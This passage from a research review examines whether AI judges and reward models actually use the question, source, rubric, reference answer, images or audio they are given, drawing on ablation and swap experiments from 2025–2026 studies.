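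It is also unclear what accuracy a good scorer should reach. Language models wrote the prompts and responses and did most of the checking, and Zhou and Li don't report how often people would choose the intended response. Skywork V2 got 73 percent of pairs right on chat and safety tasks but only 66 percent on math and code. All the math and code responses are correct, and Zhou and Li think these tasks leave less room for differences in style. Some of its errors there may be on pairs where people would also disagree about which response fits best.

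## Do language-model judges use the question, source, rubric and response?

In studies from 2025 and 2026, changing the question, source, rubric, reference answer or response could change an AI judge's verdict. Changes to the source or reference answer often had a large effect. But judges tend to keep their verdict when an input contradicts what they learned in training, and one small judge's verdicts depended only weakly even on the response being judged.

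### Predicting verdicts from the rubric alone

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues, 2026) tested how well a classifier could predict a judge's verdicts from the rubric alone. Most of the data came from HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with criteria written by clinicians. Four small language models wrote responses, and another, Qwen2.5 7B, judged whether each response met each criterion. The researchers then trained PubMedBERT, a language model for medical text, to predict the verdict from the criterion's wording.

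The study used about 43,000 criteria from the main HealthBench set, 11,000 from a harder set, and 2,500 from ResearchRubrics, which covers research questions outside medicine. Training used 80 percent of each set, and testing used the rest. The table gives the HealthBench results in percent. Balanced accuracy is the average of the classifier's accuracy on criteria judged "met" and its accuracy on those judged "not met", so a classifier that always gives the same verdict scores 50.

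| Responses written by | Classifier accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Most common verdict, main set | Most common verdict, harder set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 82.6 | 80.1 | 89.4 | 76.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84.2 | 81.7 | 88.1 | 79.3 |
| MedGemma 4B | 88.6 | 86.7 | 83.4 | 78.3 |
| MMed-Llama 3 8B | 90.0 | 88.1 | 78.3 | 88.4 |

For Gemma and Llama, the classifier's ordinary accuracy is lower than the score for always giving the most common verdict on the main set. This doesn't mean that it learned nothing, because its balanced accuracy was at least 80 percent for all four models, and the researchers corrected for the imbalance between verdicts in training, which can lower ordinary accuracy. The exact figures are uncertain because the paper's comparison with other classifiers gives different accuracies for PubMedBERT (86.5 percent for Gemma, 79.2 percent for MedGemma and 78.2 percent for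 Llama) without explaining the difference.

The main objection is that some criteria are harder to meet than others. Suppose one criterion is advising the user to see a doctor if symptoms persist, which 90 percent of responses do, and another is naming a particular drug interaction, which 10 percent do. A judge that assesses every response correctly will mark the first criterion as met 90 percent of the time and the second 10 percent of the time. A classifier given only the criteria can predict 90 percent of these verdicts, even though the judge made no mistakes.

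The wording of the criteria fits this explanation. Criteria judged "not met" were longer on average and contained "fail" and "not" more often. A criterion that describes a fault, such as failing to mention emergency services, should usually get "not met", because most responses don't have any given fault. Bagaria and colleagues argue that peculiarities of the datasets are unlikely to explain the result, partly because the classifier never sees the response. But some criteria can be hard for any response to meet, and a classifier could learn this from their wording alone, so the datasets could still explain the result.

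Training the same classifier on clinicians' verdicts would be a useful control. If it predicted those verdicts equally well, its success would reflect the difficulty of the criteria rather than a fault in the judge.

### Reversing the response or the rubric

Bagaria and colleagues recognized that difficulty could explain their result, so they also tested the judge with counterfactual edits. They chose one criterion for each of 500 HealthBench conversations and had Mistral 7B write one response that met it and one that violated it, which gave 493 usable pairs. The conversation and criterion stayed the same within each pair, so a good judge should label one response "met" and the other "not met".

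| Verdicts on the two responses | Pairs | Share | Expected from coin tosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 186 | 37.7% | 25% |
| Both wrong | 88 | 17.8% | 25% |
| "Met" for both | 107 | 21.7% | 25% |
| "Not met" for both | 112 | 22.7% | 25% |

The judge was right on 59.9 percent of individual responses, compared with 50 percent for guessing. It therefore used the response, but not reliably. In pairs where both verdicts were wrong, the response still changed the verdict, but in the wrong direction.

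The other test kept the response and used Mistral 7B to reverse the criteria for 1,000 conversations. The judge's verdict changed for 16.8 percent of Gemma's responses and 32.2 percent of Llama's. In nearly all the other cases, the verdict was "not met" for both the original criterion and its reverse. This happened for 82.4 percent of Gemma's responses and 64.7 percent of Llama's.

Some of these double rejections may be correct. If a criterion asks the response to recommend antibiotics and the reversed one asks it to advise against them, a response that never mentions antibiotics meets neither. The test is fair only if each response meets exactly one of the two criteria. The researchers checked by hand whether the rewritten criteria reversed the original meaning, but they don't report how many met this stricter condition.

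Both tests also depend on a small model's ability to write medical text that meets or violates a clinician's criterion. The researchers used a sampling temperature of 1.0 for all their model queries, which makes outputs vary between runs. They don't report how often the verdict changes when the input stays the same. They tested only one judge, a 7-billion-parameter model much weaker than those most developers would now use. The results are good evidence that this judge was unreliable, but they provide little evidence about stronger ones.

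### Sources: right, wrong and missing

Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), who work at the company Hosho, tested stronger judges in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on seven public benchmarks, although many of the tests used only Gemini. They kept the judge the same and changed its input. Before running the tests, they wrote down predictions with numerical thresholds, and 32 of the 81 predictions they tested met the threshold.

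In one example, a user asks what it costs to add a second floor to a house. The response says that the retrieved passages don't give enough information to tell. This sounds careful, so the mistake can be detected only by checking the passages, one of which gives a range of prices per square foot. The judge found no error in three attempts without the passages, but pointed out the price range when it had them.

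The source made a large difference on LLM-AggreFact, where the judge decides whether a document supports a claim. On 1,100 claims, the three judges' balanced accuracy was 56.5 to 58.7 percent without the document and 77.5 to 79.5 percent with it.

This shows that the judges use a source, but they might just be more careful whenever any document is present. Kumar and colleagues tested this by giving Gemini, as a placebo, the source from a different example of the same task and similar length. They used RAGTruth, a dataset in which people marked the errors in responses based on retrieved passages.

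| Source | Marked errors found | False alarms per error-free response |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.7% | 12.4 |
| From another example | 76.1% | 20.9 |
| Correct source | 92.3% | 7.5 |

The researchers describe the extra complaints under the wrong source as accusation without evidence. To an auditor, they also suggest that the judge compares the response with the document. A judge checking for support should find the claims in a response about house prices unsupported if the passages supplied are about something else. The correct source reduced false alarms and the wrong one increased them, so the document's content mattered, not just its presence.

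The share of errors found is less reliable than the false-alarm figures because it depends on how complaints are matched to marked errors. A small language model did the matching by deciding whether each complaint identified a marked error. On a larger RAGTruth sample, this method gave a share of 65 percent without the source and 91 percent with it. A stricter method based on overlap with the quoted text gave 95 percent without the source and 92 percent with it.

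Gemini also depended on the relevant part of the source. It found 92.7 percent of the marked errors when given the full source, and 90.8 percent when given only the three sentences most similar to each claim, about 11 percent of the text. When the researchers removed those three sentences and kept the rest, false alarms nearly tripled.

On other tasks, the source made little difference. In HaluEval, a benchmark of correct and hallucinated responses, including the source raised balanced accuracy from 61.4 to 63.9 percent for dialogue and from 68.9 to 70.0 percent for summaries of long documents. Neither gain was clearly different from zero. An auditor can't assume that a judge that uses the source in one task will use it in another.

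### When leaving out the question helps

When Gemini judged HaluEval's question-answering examples without a source, removing the question raised its balanced accuracy from 64.5 to 79.0 percent. Kumar and colleagues had predicted a drop of at least 10 points. Gemini wrongly flagged 54 percent of the correct answers when given the question and 20 percent when given only the answer.

The researchers suggest that the question led the judge to think of its own answer, use it as a kind of reference, and mark down anything different. They can't confirm this, because the two conditions also used differently worded prompts. Rerunning both with the same wording, and replacing the question with a generic one, would separate the effects.

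*Do Before You Judge* (2025) supports the idea that a judge can use its own answer this way, although its method requires the judge to do so. The judge first answers the question, then uses that answer as a reference for scoring someone else's. This made judges better at identifying wrong answers when their own answer was right. When their own answer was wrong, they did worse, because they could reject a correct answer for disagreeing with it.

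The score of 79.0 percent with neither the question nor the source also means that a judge can often identify HaluEval's hallucinated answers from the answers alone. If the judge was using style as the cue, adding the question could have lowered accuracy by making it rely less on a shortcut that worked on this dataset.

### Acting on the verdicts of a judge that lacks an input

A judge that lacks the necessary material sometimes criticizes the response anyway. Kumar and colleagues measured the harm by having the model that wrote the response revise it after seeing the judge's complaints. They checked the results with a program or answer key, with help from a language model on HaluEval. The table shows the percentage of requirements met or answers correct after one revision. In IFEval, responses must follow instructions that a program can check, such as a length limit.

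| Feedback | IFEval | HaluEval questions | GSM8K math problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before revision | 84 | 77 | 88 |
| Judge without the material | 70 | 73 | 85 |
| Judge with the material | 88 | 78 | 86 |
| Only an instruction to revise | 87 | 74 | 69 |
| Errors reported by the checker | 90 | 81 | 91 |

On IFEval, the judge without the material saw only the response. Its feedback led the models to fix 90 requirements and break 331 that they had already met. When the models received only an instruction to revise, they fixed 98 and broke 56. In a subset of 300 responses, the share of requirements met fell from 85.1 to 73.1 percent after one round of this judge's feedback, and to 68.3 percent after three.

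Few developers would hide the whole task from a judge. In a more realistic test, the judge saw the user's general request but not the specific requirements, as if those were in a hidden system prompt. The judge's feedback still lowered the share of requirements met by 8.0 percentage points, while a plain instruction to revise raised it by 5.9 points.

The evidence against the judge is weaker on the other two benchmarks. On HaluEval, where the judge had the question but no source, its feedback did about as much harm as simply telling the model to revise. On GSM8K, simply telling the model to revise did far more harm than the judge's feedback, probably because it led the model to change solutions that were already correct. When Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced Gemini as the judge, feedback based on the full material raised scores on all three benchmarks by 6 to 16 points.

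### Criteria and official answers

In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, Lin (2026) removed parts of the scoring standard to find which ones judges need. The study used 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national exams. GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, each at three levels of reasoning effort, wrote answers and served as judges. Each judge graded every answer three times.

These judges used the response. A blank answer sheet scored zero all 432 times, and the official answers averaged 99.0 percent of full marks. Differences between the models' answers explained 95.6 percent of the variation in scores, while differences between judges explained 0.2 percent.

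For 12 of the questions, Lin first removed the scoring criteria but kept the official answer, then removed the official answer too. Lin measured the intraclass correlation, the share of variation in scores that comes from differences between answers rather than disagreement between judges. It is 1 if the judges agree on every answer's score.

| What the judge received | Intraclass correlation |
|---|---|
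| Criteria and official answer | 0.880 |
| Official answer only | 0.888 |
| Neither | 0.628 |

Without the official answer, scores also rose by 7.4 percent of full marks. Judges could still separate good and bad answers to a math question and a civics question, which they could work out for themselves. On questions where they needed the official answer to check a response, the spread in scores between answers fell to about a third of what it had been.

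Lin concludes that the judges rely almost entirely on the official answer. The experiment doesn't quite show this, because it never removed the official answer while keeping the criteria. The criteria may contain much of the same information. If so, either one would be enough, and removing the criteria would change little even if the judges normally relied on them. Three of the 12 questions also had no official answer, so for those, both tests left the judge with only the question and the response.

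A reference answer can also mislead a judge when many answers are acceptable. Kumar and colleagues had Gemini judge news summaries using the original article, a reference summary written by a person, both, or neither. Adding the reference summary to the article made Gemini's judgments much worse.

| Material for checking the summary | Balanced accuracy | Correct sentences wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
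| Neither | 56.5% | 80% |
| Reference summary | 55.2% | 85% |
| Article | 76.9% | 31% |
| Article and reference summary | 61.8% | 70% |

A good summary can include facts that the reference summary leaves out, but the judge seems to have treated such facts as errors even when the article supported them. On HaluEval's questions, which each have one correct answer, the reference raised balanced accuracy from 64.5 to 91.9 percent, more than the source did. The judge used the reference in both tasks, but the reference was a good standard only for question answering.

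### Why agreement doesn't show that judges used an input

An auditor can't tell from agreement between judges which of them used the rubric. Suppose three judges ignore the rubric and score every response by its length. They will agree perfectly whether or not they are given the rubric. Three judges that follow the rubric exactly will also agree perfectly, even if the rubric becomes stricter, because they will all lower their scores together.

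A fall in agreement after removing an input is better evidence, because the removal must have changed at least one judge's scores. Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026) ran this test on Thai bar exam essays in *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*. Claude 4.6 Opus, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro each graded 15 answers from 0 to 10. The judges normally received the question, the official grading regulation, a model answer and the candidate's answer.

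The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level. Alpha was 0.77 with all the inputs, 0.57 without the regulation and 0.47 without the model answer. Removing the model answer changed individual scores by up to 3.5 points. The judges therefore used both documents. With only 15 answers, the sizes of these effects are uncertain, and the 95 percent confidence interval for the 0.77 runs from 0.54 to 0.91.

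The same study has a clear example of agreement that can't have come from the rubric. Three answers reached the right conclusion but didn't cite a decisive section of the law. The regulation has no rule for grading this omission. One human examiner considered the reasoning unusable and gave the answers 1, 1 and 2, while the other two gave them between 6 and 8. All three AI judges gave scores between 5.5 and 7.

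Akarajaradwong and colleagues then tested 23 more models, bringing the total to 26. Of these, 22 gave these answers scores close to those of the two more generous examiners, and none consistently matched the stricter one. Since the regulation leaves the matter open, the models' agreement must have come from something else, such as the model answer or similar training. Someone who saw only the high agreement might wrongly attribute it to the regulation.

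Measured agreement also depends on how much scores vary between answers. Six of Lin's questions had no published criteria, and the judges' intraclass correlation on them was only 0.466. The judges disagreed by about as many points as on other questions, but the correlation was low because they gave all the answers nearly the same score.

### Changing what the rubric asks for

A more direct test changes the rubric and checks whether the verdict changes as it should. Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026) did this in *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, using reports on security problems in 12 imaginary cloud-computing systems. They wrote 24 correct reports and 48 with a planted flaw, such as a missed or invented problem. The judge compared each report with a list of the system's contents and answered yes-or-no questions about it. A report passed only if every answer was yes.

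Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 95.8 percent of the correct reports and rejected all the flawed ones when it used six checks per system written by a person. When it used 12 checks written by a language model, it again rejected all the flawed reports but passed only 4.2 percent of the correct ones. Many of the model-written checks required things the task didn't, such as a recommendation to disable anonymous access. Claude Haiku 5.5 and Opus 5.5 gave almost the same results, so the judges were following the checks even when the checks were bad.

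The rubric also led the judges to detect omissions they would otherwise have missed. Without any checks, Sonnet passed every report that had missed a problem, while Haiku passed 83.3 percent of them and Opus 75.0 percent. With the handwritten checks, Sonnet passed none of them.

These results also show why being able to predict a judge's verdicts from the rubric alone is weak evidence that the judge ignores the reports. For the 24 correct reports, guessing "pass" under the handwritten checks and "fail" under the other rubrics predicts Sonnet's verdict with 95.8 percent accuracy. Yet Sonnet's verdicts did depend on the reports, since they separated correct from flawed ones almost perfectly under the handwritten checks. Asgari and colleagues likewise consider Bagaria and colleagues' finding consistent with the idea that rubrics determine how strict a judge is.

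To find which checks were responsible, they used Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing credit among contributors. If the checks are added to the rubric one at a time in random order, a report is rejected as soon as a check it fails is added. When a report fails three checks, each of the three is equally likely to be added first, so each gets a third of the responsibility. In general, each of k failed checks gets 1/k and the rest get nothing.

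In a larger set with 36 correct reports, the handwritten checks caused one wrong rejection, and an early set of model-written checks caused 34. The method can therefore identify bad checks, but it takes the judge's yes-or-no answers as given and doesn't measure how much they depended on the report, the source or the wording of the check.

Kumar and colleagues used Shapley values to measure how much each input affected Gemini's error detection on 166 RAGTruth responses. They tested every combination of the question, the source and a list of what counts as an error, then averaged the effect of adding each input. The source accounted for the entire 32.2-point gain in errors found. The list reduced false alarms the most, by 3.59 per error-free response. The question improved neither measure, which is reasonable when the task is to check a response against its source. They chose this analysis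 after the results of a broader version, which also varied the type of judge, did not match their prediction.

### When an input contradicts the judge

The tests above mostly use inputs that a well-informed judge would accept. An auditor can test whether a judge follows the reference answer or relies on what it learned in training by replacing the reference with one that contradicts that training. If the question is "What is the capital of Australia?" and the new reference is "Sydney", a judge instructed to grade against the reference should accept "Sydney" and reject "Canberra".

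*Judging Against the Reference* (2026) swapped the references given to judges and found that the judges often failed to follow the new ones. When a judge's own belief conflicted with the original reference but matched the swapped one, the gap in accuracy between original and swapped references almost disappeared. The researchers conclude that the judges understood the task but gave priority to their own knowledge when it conflicted with the reference.

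The failures with contradictory references are more informative than the results with matching ones, because a judge that relied only on its own knowledge would also do well when the reference agreed with that knowledge. Ordinary benchmarks can therefore miss judges that ignore the reference, since most of their references are correct.

*Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (2026) reports a case in which a judge relied on its own view of what was correct instead of the reference, even though nobody had deliberately swapped the reference. The researchers checked 30 verdicts from Gemini 2.5 Flash by hand and found one error. The question was "The cat in the hat boy and girl?", and the response explained that the boy and girl have no names. The judge accepted this because it is true, but the reference answered a different interpretation of the question.

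Some developers use instructions to keep judges from ignoring the reference answer. The judge prompt in *VerifyBench* (2025), a benchmark for judges that use reference answers, tells the model to rely only on the reference and not to check the answer itself. Swapping in a different reference would show whether the model follows this instruction.

Safety judges have a similar problem with policies. In *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models that classify requests as safe or unsafe. One test used 194 English requests containing slang or references from after July 2024, which the models were unlikely to know. Explaining the unfamiliar term raised the average F1 score by 0.06, or about 10 percent. F1 combines the share of unsafe requests that a model flags with the share of flagged requests that are unsafe. Explanations from other examples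 caused no notable drop in performance.

The judges were right to ignore those irrelevant explanations, because a note about a slang word that doesn't appear in the request shouldn't affect whether the request is safe. In Kumar and colleagues' test, by contrast, the prompt presented the wrong source as the standard for checking the response. Whether a judge should react to a transplant depends on the role the prompt gives the replaced text.

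The judges did much worse when the safety policy itself changed. A policy might, for example, classify requests about alcohol as unsafe because the service operates in a country that restricts it. Alloula and colleagues found that the judges mostly kept applying the boundary between safe and unsafe that they had learned in training, even when the prompt specified a different one.

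## Do judges of images, video and sound use what they are shown?

Judges that check a written answer against an image, video or recording are easier to audit than text-only judges because the text forms a complete task by itself. Deleting the prompt from a text reward model's input leaves a response without the request it answers, but deleting a photograph leaves a question and two answers, which is an ordinary input for a language model. An auditor can therefore train a text-only baseline, much like the question-only models in visual question answering. The auditor can also swap in a different photograph without changing the text.

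Other judges score images or recordings that an AI system made. Without the image or recording, the judge has nothing to score, so it should do no better than the text alone allows.

### Reward models trained and tested without images

Li, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *The Devil Is in the Details*, built reward models from InternVL2-8B, which reads images and text. They trained on three preference datasets, in which each example had an image, a question and two answers. In VLFeedback, GPT-4V judged the answers. In RLHF-V, people corrected errors in a model's answers. In POVID, each rejected answer was a good answer with false details inserted.

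The table gives pair accuracy, in percent, on new examples from the same dataset that the reward model was trained on.

| Training | Test | VLFeedback | POVID | RLHF-V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With images | With images | 87.1 | 100.0 | 87.0 |
| Without images | Without images | 85.4 | 99.5 | 85.5 |
| Without images | With images | 86.2 | 99.8 | 84.0 |
| With images | Without images | 82.5 | 98.8 | 84.3 |

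Reward models that never received an image lost only 1.2 points on average, so these datasets hardly require images. In the last row, models trained with images lost 2.8 points when tested without them, so they mostly didn't need the images either. This doesn't show how they would react to an image that contradicted the text.

Answer length explains little of the text-only accuracy, which fell only slightly when Li and colleagues balanced the lengths of the preferred and rejected answers. In POVID, the false details often had nothing to do with the question, so a model could learn to reject answers with irrelevant description.

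Li and colleagues' reward models averaged 91.4 percent accuracy on the dataset they were trained on, but only 68.1 percent on other datasets. The model trained on POVID scored 100 percent on its own test set and 47.8 percent on RLHF-V, slightly worse than guessing. More training data made little difference. A model trained on 3,000 VLFeedback instructions scored 78.8 percent on the other two datasets, compared with 79.3 percent for one trained on 79,000.

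To connect this decline to the text, they split each unfamiliar test set by whether a text-only reward model ordered the pair correctly, much as Gururangan and colleagues had separated easy and hard examples. On average, the reward models with images were 39.5 points less accurate on the pairs that the text-only models got wrong than on the rest. This gap may overstate how much the models with images rely on text, because pairs that one model gets wrong are also more likely to be hard or mislabeled.

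Their repair gives more weight to training pairs that the text can't explain. It trains two copies of the reward model together, one with images and one without, and multiplies the first copy's loss on each pair by

weight = text-only loss / (text-only loss + full-input loss)

If the text-only copy has a loss of 0.9 on a pair and the full-input copy has a loss of 0.3, the weight is 0.75. If the text-only loss is 0.1 instead, the weight is 0.25. The developer discards the text-only copy after training, so the repaired reward model takes no more compute to run.

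The repair raised average accuracy on unfamiliar datasets from 68.1 to 78.5 percent and lowered it on familiar ones from 91.4 to 90.2 percent. Versions with 2 and 4 billion parameters gained 6.4 and 6.8 points on unfamiliar data. The repaired models also chose better answers in best-of-64 selection. On MM-Vet, a test of questions about images, the score was 43.4 without selection, 39.9 with the ordinary reward model trained on RLHF-V, and 44.5 with the repaired one.

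Better accuracy on new datasets is indirect evidence that the repaired models use the images more. The gap between pairs that the text-only models got right and pairs they got wrong also shrank in every combination of datasets. Swapping the images would test image use directly.

### When writing style reveals the author

People's preferences can also depend on which model wrote an answer. *Style over Substance* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studies EmoPrefer, a benchmark in which a judge receives a video and two descriptions of the emotions in it, and must predict which description a person considered more accurate. In the version the paper focuses on, seven AI models wrote the descriptions, and the two in each pair always come from different models.

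They trained a logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, on 18 numbers. Four describe the lengths of the two descriptions, and the other 14 record which model wrote each one. The classifier never received the words, the video or the sound. The table compares this classifier with judges that Yang and colleagues fine-tuned from models with 7 billion parameters. The scores are weighted F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two possible answers, weighted by how often each is correct.

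| Predictor | All 1,625 pairs | 552 pairs that contradict the usual win rates |
|---|---|---|
| Lengths | 56.1 | 18.8 |
| Authors | 65.5 | 6.5 |
| Lengths and authors | 65.8 | 9.8 |
| Fine-tuned judge, text only | 66.5 | 20.4 |
| Fine-tuned judge, text, video and sound | 66.8 | 27.5 |

The fine-tuned judges did not receive the names of the models that wrote the descriptions, but the writing style identifies them. A classifier that counted words and two-word phrases identified the model 99.5 percent of the time, compared with 14.3 percent for guessing. Knowing the model helps predict the human choice because the seven models' win rates ranged from 32 to 79 percent. Always choosing the description by the model with the higher win rate matches the human choice in 66 percent of pairs.

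In the other 552 pairs, the person preferred the description by the model that wins less often. The text-only judge still chose the model that wins more often in 79.7 percent of these pairs, and the judge with video and sound did so in 73.0 percent.

These pairs are a severe test, partly because only one person labeled each pair, so some of the labels that contradict the usual ranking are probably mistakes. A model may also win often because its descriptions are more accurate, so an uncertain judge would be right to favor it. But a judge that could check the descriptions against the video should still have had a clear advantage, and it had almost none. On 310 pairs with descriptions of similar length, the text-only judge scored 65.6 and the judge with video and sound scored 65.3. The number of pairs that only one judge got right was also nearly the same for both, at 38 and 37.

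Yang and colleagues then tried to remove the style signal. They trained a reward model with three outputs that add up to the total reward. They trained one output to follow length and another to follow the author's win rate, and penalized any correlation between the third output and these two features. They used only the third output in the test.

With text alone, this output scored 50.5, about the same as guessing, compared with 61.3 when trained without the penalty. With video and sound, it scored 46.2, compared with 58.2 for an ordinary reward model. It chose the usual winner in only 42.4 percent of the pairs that contradict the win rates, so it had learned a slight bias against the usual winner.

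Without length and authorship, the judges therefore had little information to use. This doesn't mean that people chose by style. If one model describes emotions more accurately, its accuracy is correlated with its win rate, and the penalty removes both. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they may have removed legitimate signs of quality.

### Missing, wrong and irrelevant images

If a judge needs no special training, an auditor can change the image directly. Lee, Park and Im (2026), in *MM-JudgeBias*, asked 26 models to score answers about images on a scale of 1 to 10, then removed or replaced the image or the question. They report the drop in score as a fraction of the largest possible drop. A drop from 9 to 5, for example, gives (9 − 5)/(9 − 1), or 0.5. The table shows three models and the average over all models and settings.

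| Judge | Black image | No question | Neither | Unrelated image | Unrelated question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.91 | 0.28 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| Average | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.98 |

Nearly every judge gave a very low score when the question didn't match the answer, but many missed a mismatch between the answer and the image. GPT-5.1 lost only 30 percent of the possible points with an unrelated image. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

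The results for missing inputs are harder to interpret, because a judge that can't see the image can't tell whether the answer is wrong, and the main test still required it to give a score. When Lee and colleagues let GPT-5 mini decline, it declined on 17 percent of the examples. Its remaining scores fell even less when inputs were missing than when it had to score every example, so being forced to score doesn't explain the result. Swapping in an unrelated image is still the clearer test, as swapping in a wrong question was for the math reward models.

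A change in the verdict doesn't always mean that the judge used the image properly. Omar, Jabarin and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not What the Image Shows*, asked 13 judges to label how literally a phrase was meant in a sentence, using four labels. The image should make no difference to this task. "Kicked the bucket", for instance, is figurative in a sentence about a death and literal in one about spilled water. The judges saw each of the 200 sentences with an image of the phrase's intended meaning, with an image of the opposite meaning, and with no image. The main prompts told them to ignore the image.

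Adding the matching image changed 20.5 percent of the labels, and adding the opposite one changed 19.4 percent. As a control, Omar and colleagues kept the image and deleted the instruction to ignore it. This changed 11.6 percent of the labels, fewer than adding either image did.

Omar and colleagues conclude that the judges reacted to the presence of an image, not to which image it was. Their results don't fully support this, because the same sentence got different labels with the two images in 17.1 percent of cases. But the judges didn't follow what the images showed either, since only 37 percent of those changes were toward the meaning in the opposite image.

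Agreement with the human majority barely changed, from 54.4 percent without an image to 53.7 percent with the matching image and 54.7 percent with the opposite one. The images corrected about as many labels as they made wrong, so an auditor who looked only at overall agreement would have missed their effect. Omar and colleagues didn't test an image unrelated to the phrase, so it is unclear whether one would have had the same effect.

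### Comparing images on a named criterion

VisionQ, a benchmark by Vu and colleagues, tests judges that compare images on a named criterion. Its 309 questions come from figures in computer vision papers. Each question shows the outputs of competing methods, and the correct answer is the output that the paper's authors claimed was best on that criterion.

The table shows the percent accuracy of six judges under each control. The last column gives the share of questions on which the judge chose the same output however the options were ordered.

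| Judge | Original question | "Which output is better overall?" | White tiles | Another question's images | Same choice in every order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B | 45.6 | 39.5 | 29.8 | 33.0 | 20.4 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 53.7 | 52.1 | 30.1 | 31.4 | 41.1 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 56.0 | 51.8 | 26.9 | 30.7 | 51.5 |
| MiMo v2.5 | 58.6 | 55.3 | 27.8 | 27.5 | 44.3 |
| GPT-5.3-codex | 61.2 | 52.4 | 30.4 | 26.9 | 51.1 |
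| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.9 | 63.8 | 31.1 | 30.4 | 64.7 |
| Guessing | 32.2 | 32.2 | 32.2 | 32.2 | 13.8 |

All six judges fell to about chance without the right images, so their accuracy came from the images. The judges weren't simply matching outputs to memorized copies of the published figures either. Vu and colleagues mirrored every output, which preserved relative quality but meant the outputs no longer matched the figure in the paper, and Gemini's accuracy changed by only 0.3 points.

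The criterion mattered much less. Vu and colleagues report that the judges kept 86 to 97 percent of their accuracy with the general question. That range is too generous because it gives the judges credit for lucky guesses. *Same Reward, Different Skills* (2026), which studies how much models need images, subtracts chance from both scores first:

share kept = (accuracy without the input − chance) / (accuracy with the input − chance)

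The correction can be large. On two benchmarks of questions about images, a model appeared to keep 83 and 85 percent of its accuracy without the images, but after correction the figures were 27 and 66 percent. The formula applied to VisionQ's criterion gives (63.8 − 32.2)/(70.9 − 32.2), or 82 percent, for Gemini. The six judges then range from 54 to 93 percent, with the smallest judge lowest.

Even a high corrected figure doesn't prove that a judge ignores the criterion. The correct answer is always the paper's own method or a variant of it, which may be better overall as well as on the criterion. A judge that followed the criterion would then give the same answer to both questions.

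To check the authors' claims, two people with knowledge of computer vision answered 126 of the questions without seeing the method names, the captions or the claims. When they gave an answer, the first agreed with the authors 58.4 percent of the time and the second 68.2 percent, compared with 33.9 percent for guessing. The second rater answered "cannot tell" on 30 percent of the questions. Gemini agreed with the authors on 80.9 percent of the questions where both raters did, and on 60.0 percent of those where at least one rater chose a different output.

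The authors' claims are therefore partly visible in the images, but these raters always saw the criterion. Asking other raters which output is better overall would show how much the criterion changes people's answers, and so how much it should change a judge's.

Training can raise accuracy on this task without making a judge depend on the criterion. Vu and colleagues fine-tuned the smallest Gemma model on similar questions with the options in every order. Its accuracy on questions from new papers rose from 50.4 to 61.0 percent, but neither the original nor the fine-tuned model was less accurate on these questions without the criterion.

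### Music and speech

With music judges, researchers can change the response while keeping the prompt the same. In *What Do Audio-Language Judges of Generated Music Listen For?*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) tested five open models on 2,748 clips by 31 music generators. Experts had rated each clip for musical quality and for how well it matched its text prompt.

When they removed the audio, they also estimated how well the prompt alone could predict the ratings, since some prompts tend to produce better clips than others. They based this estimate on the ratings of other generators' clips for the same prompt. Its correlation with the experts' ratings was 0.08 for quality and 0.19 for matching the prompt. Without the audio, none of the five judges exceeded 0.08 for quality, and their correlations for matching the prompt were only 0.02 to 0.07. With the audio, their correlations for quality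 rose to between 0.11 and 0.31. A single expert's ratings had a correlation of 0.61 with the other experts' average rating.

Silence is an unusual input for a music judge, so Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also replaced each clip with another generator's clip for the same prompt. They checked whether the judge's score followed the experts' rating of the new clip or of the one it replaced. For how well the clip matched the prompt, all five judges' scores followed the rating of the new clip. For quality, only the scores from Audio Flamingo 3 and Qwen3-Omni clearly did.

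Qwen3-Omni, the strongest judge, used the audio, but its quality scores partly reflected how well the music matched the prompt. When the researchers compared these scores with expert ratings of prompt match and musical quality at once, the coefficient was 0.37 for prompt match and 0.07 for musical quality. The two expert ratings are correlated, so the exact split is uncertain.

The judges relied on the audio less when they compared two clips. In a test with 600 pairs, the four smaller judges chose the same position after the clips were swapped 69 to 99 percent of the time. Music Flamingo almost always chose the second clip, but when the researchers averaged its probabilities for the two orders, its preference agreed with the experts in 66 percent of pairs. Its probabilities therefore contained some information about which clip was better, but its bias toward the second position hid that information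 in the verdicts.

The wording of the instruction also mattered. Music Flamingo's correlation with the experts ranged from 0.00 to 0.25 across three versions of the request to rate quality. An auditor who tried only one version could have concluded that this judge was useless or that it was among the better ones.

Text in the prompt can also override the audio. *Auditing Protocol-Level Shortcuts in Large Audio Language Model Judges for Speech Evaluation* (Park, Chan and colleagues, 2026) gave judges a recording together with a wrong label. Gemini 3 Flash repeated the wrong label for the speaker's emotion 58 to 85 percent of the time, depending on where the label appeared in the prompt, but never repeated a wrong label for the language. From the audio alone, it identified the emotion 47 percent of the time and the language every time, so it seems to have relied on the label when it could not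 reliably identify the answer from the audio.

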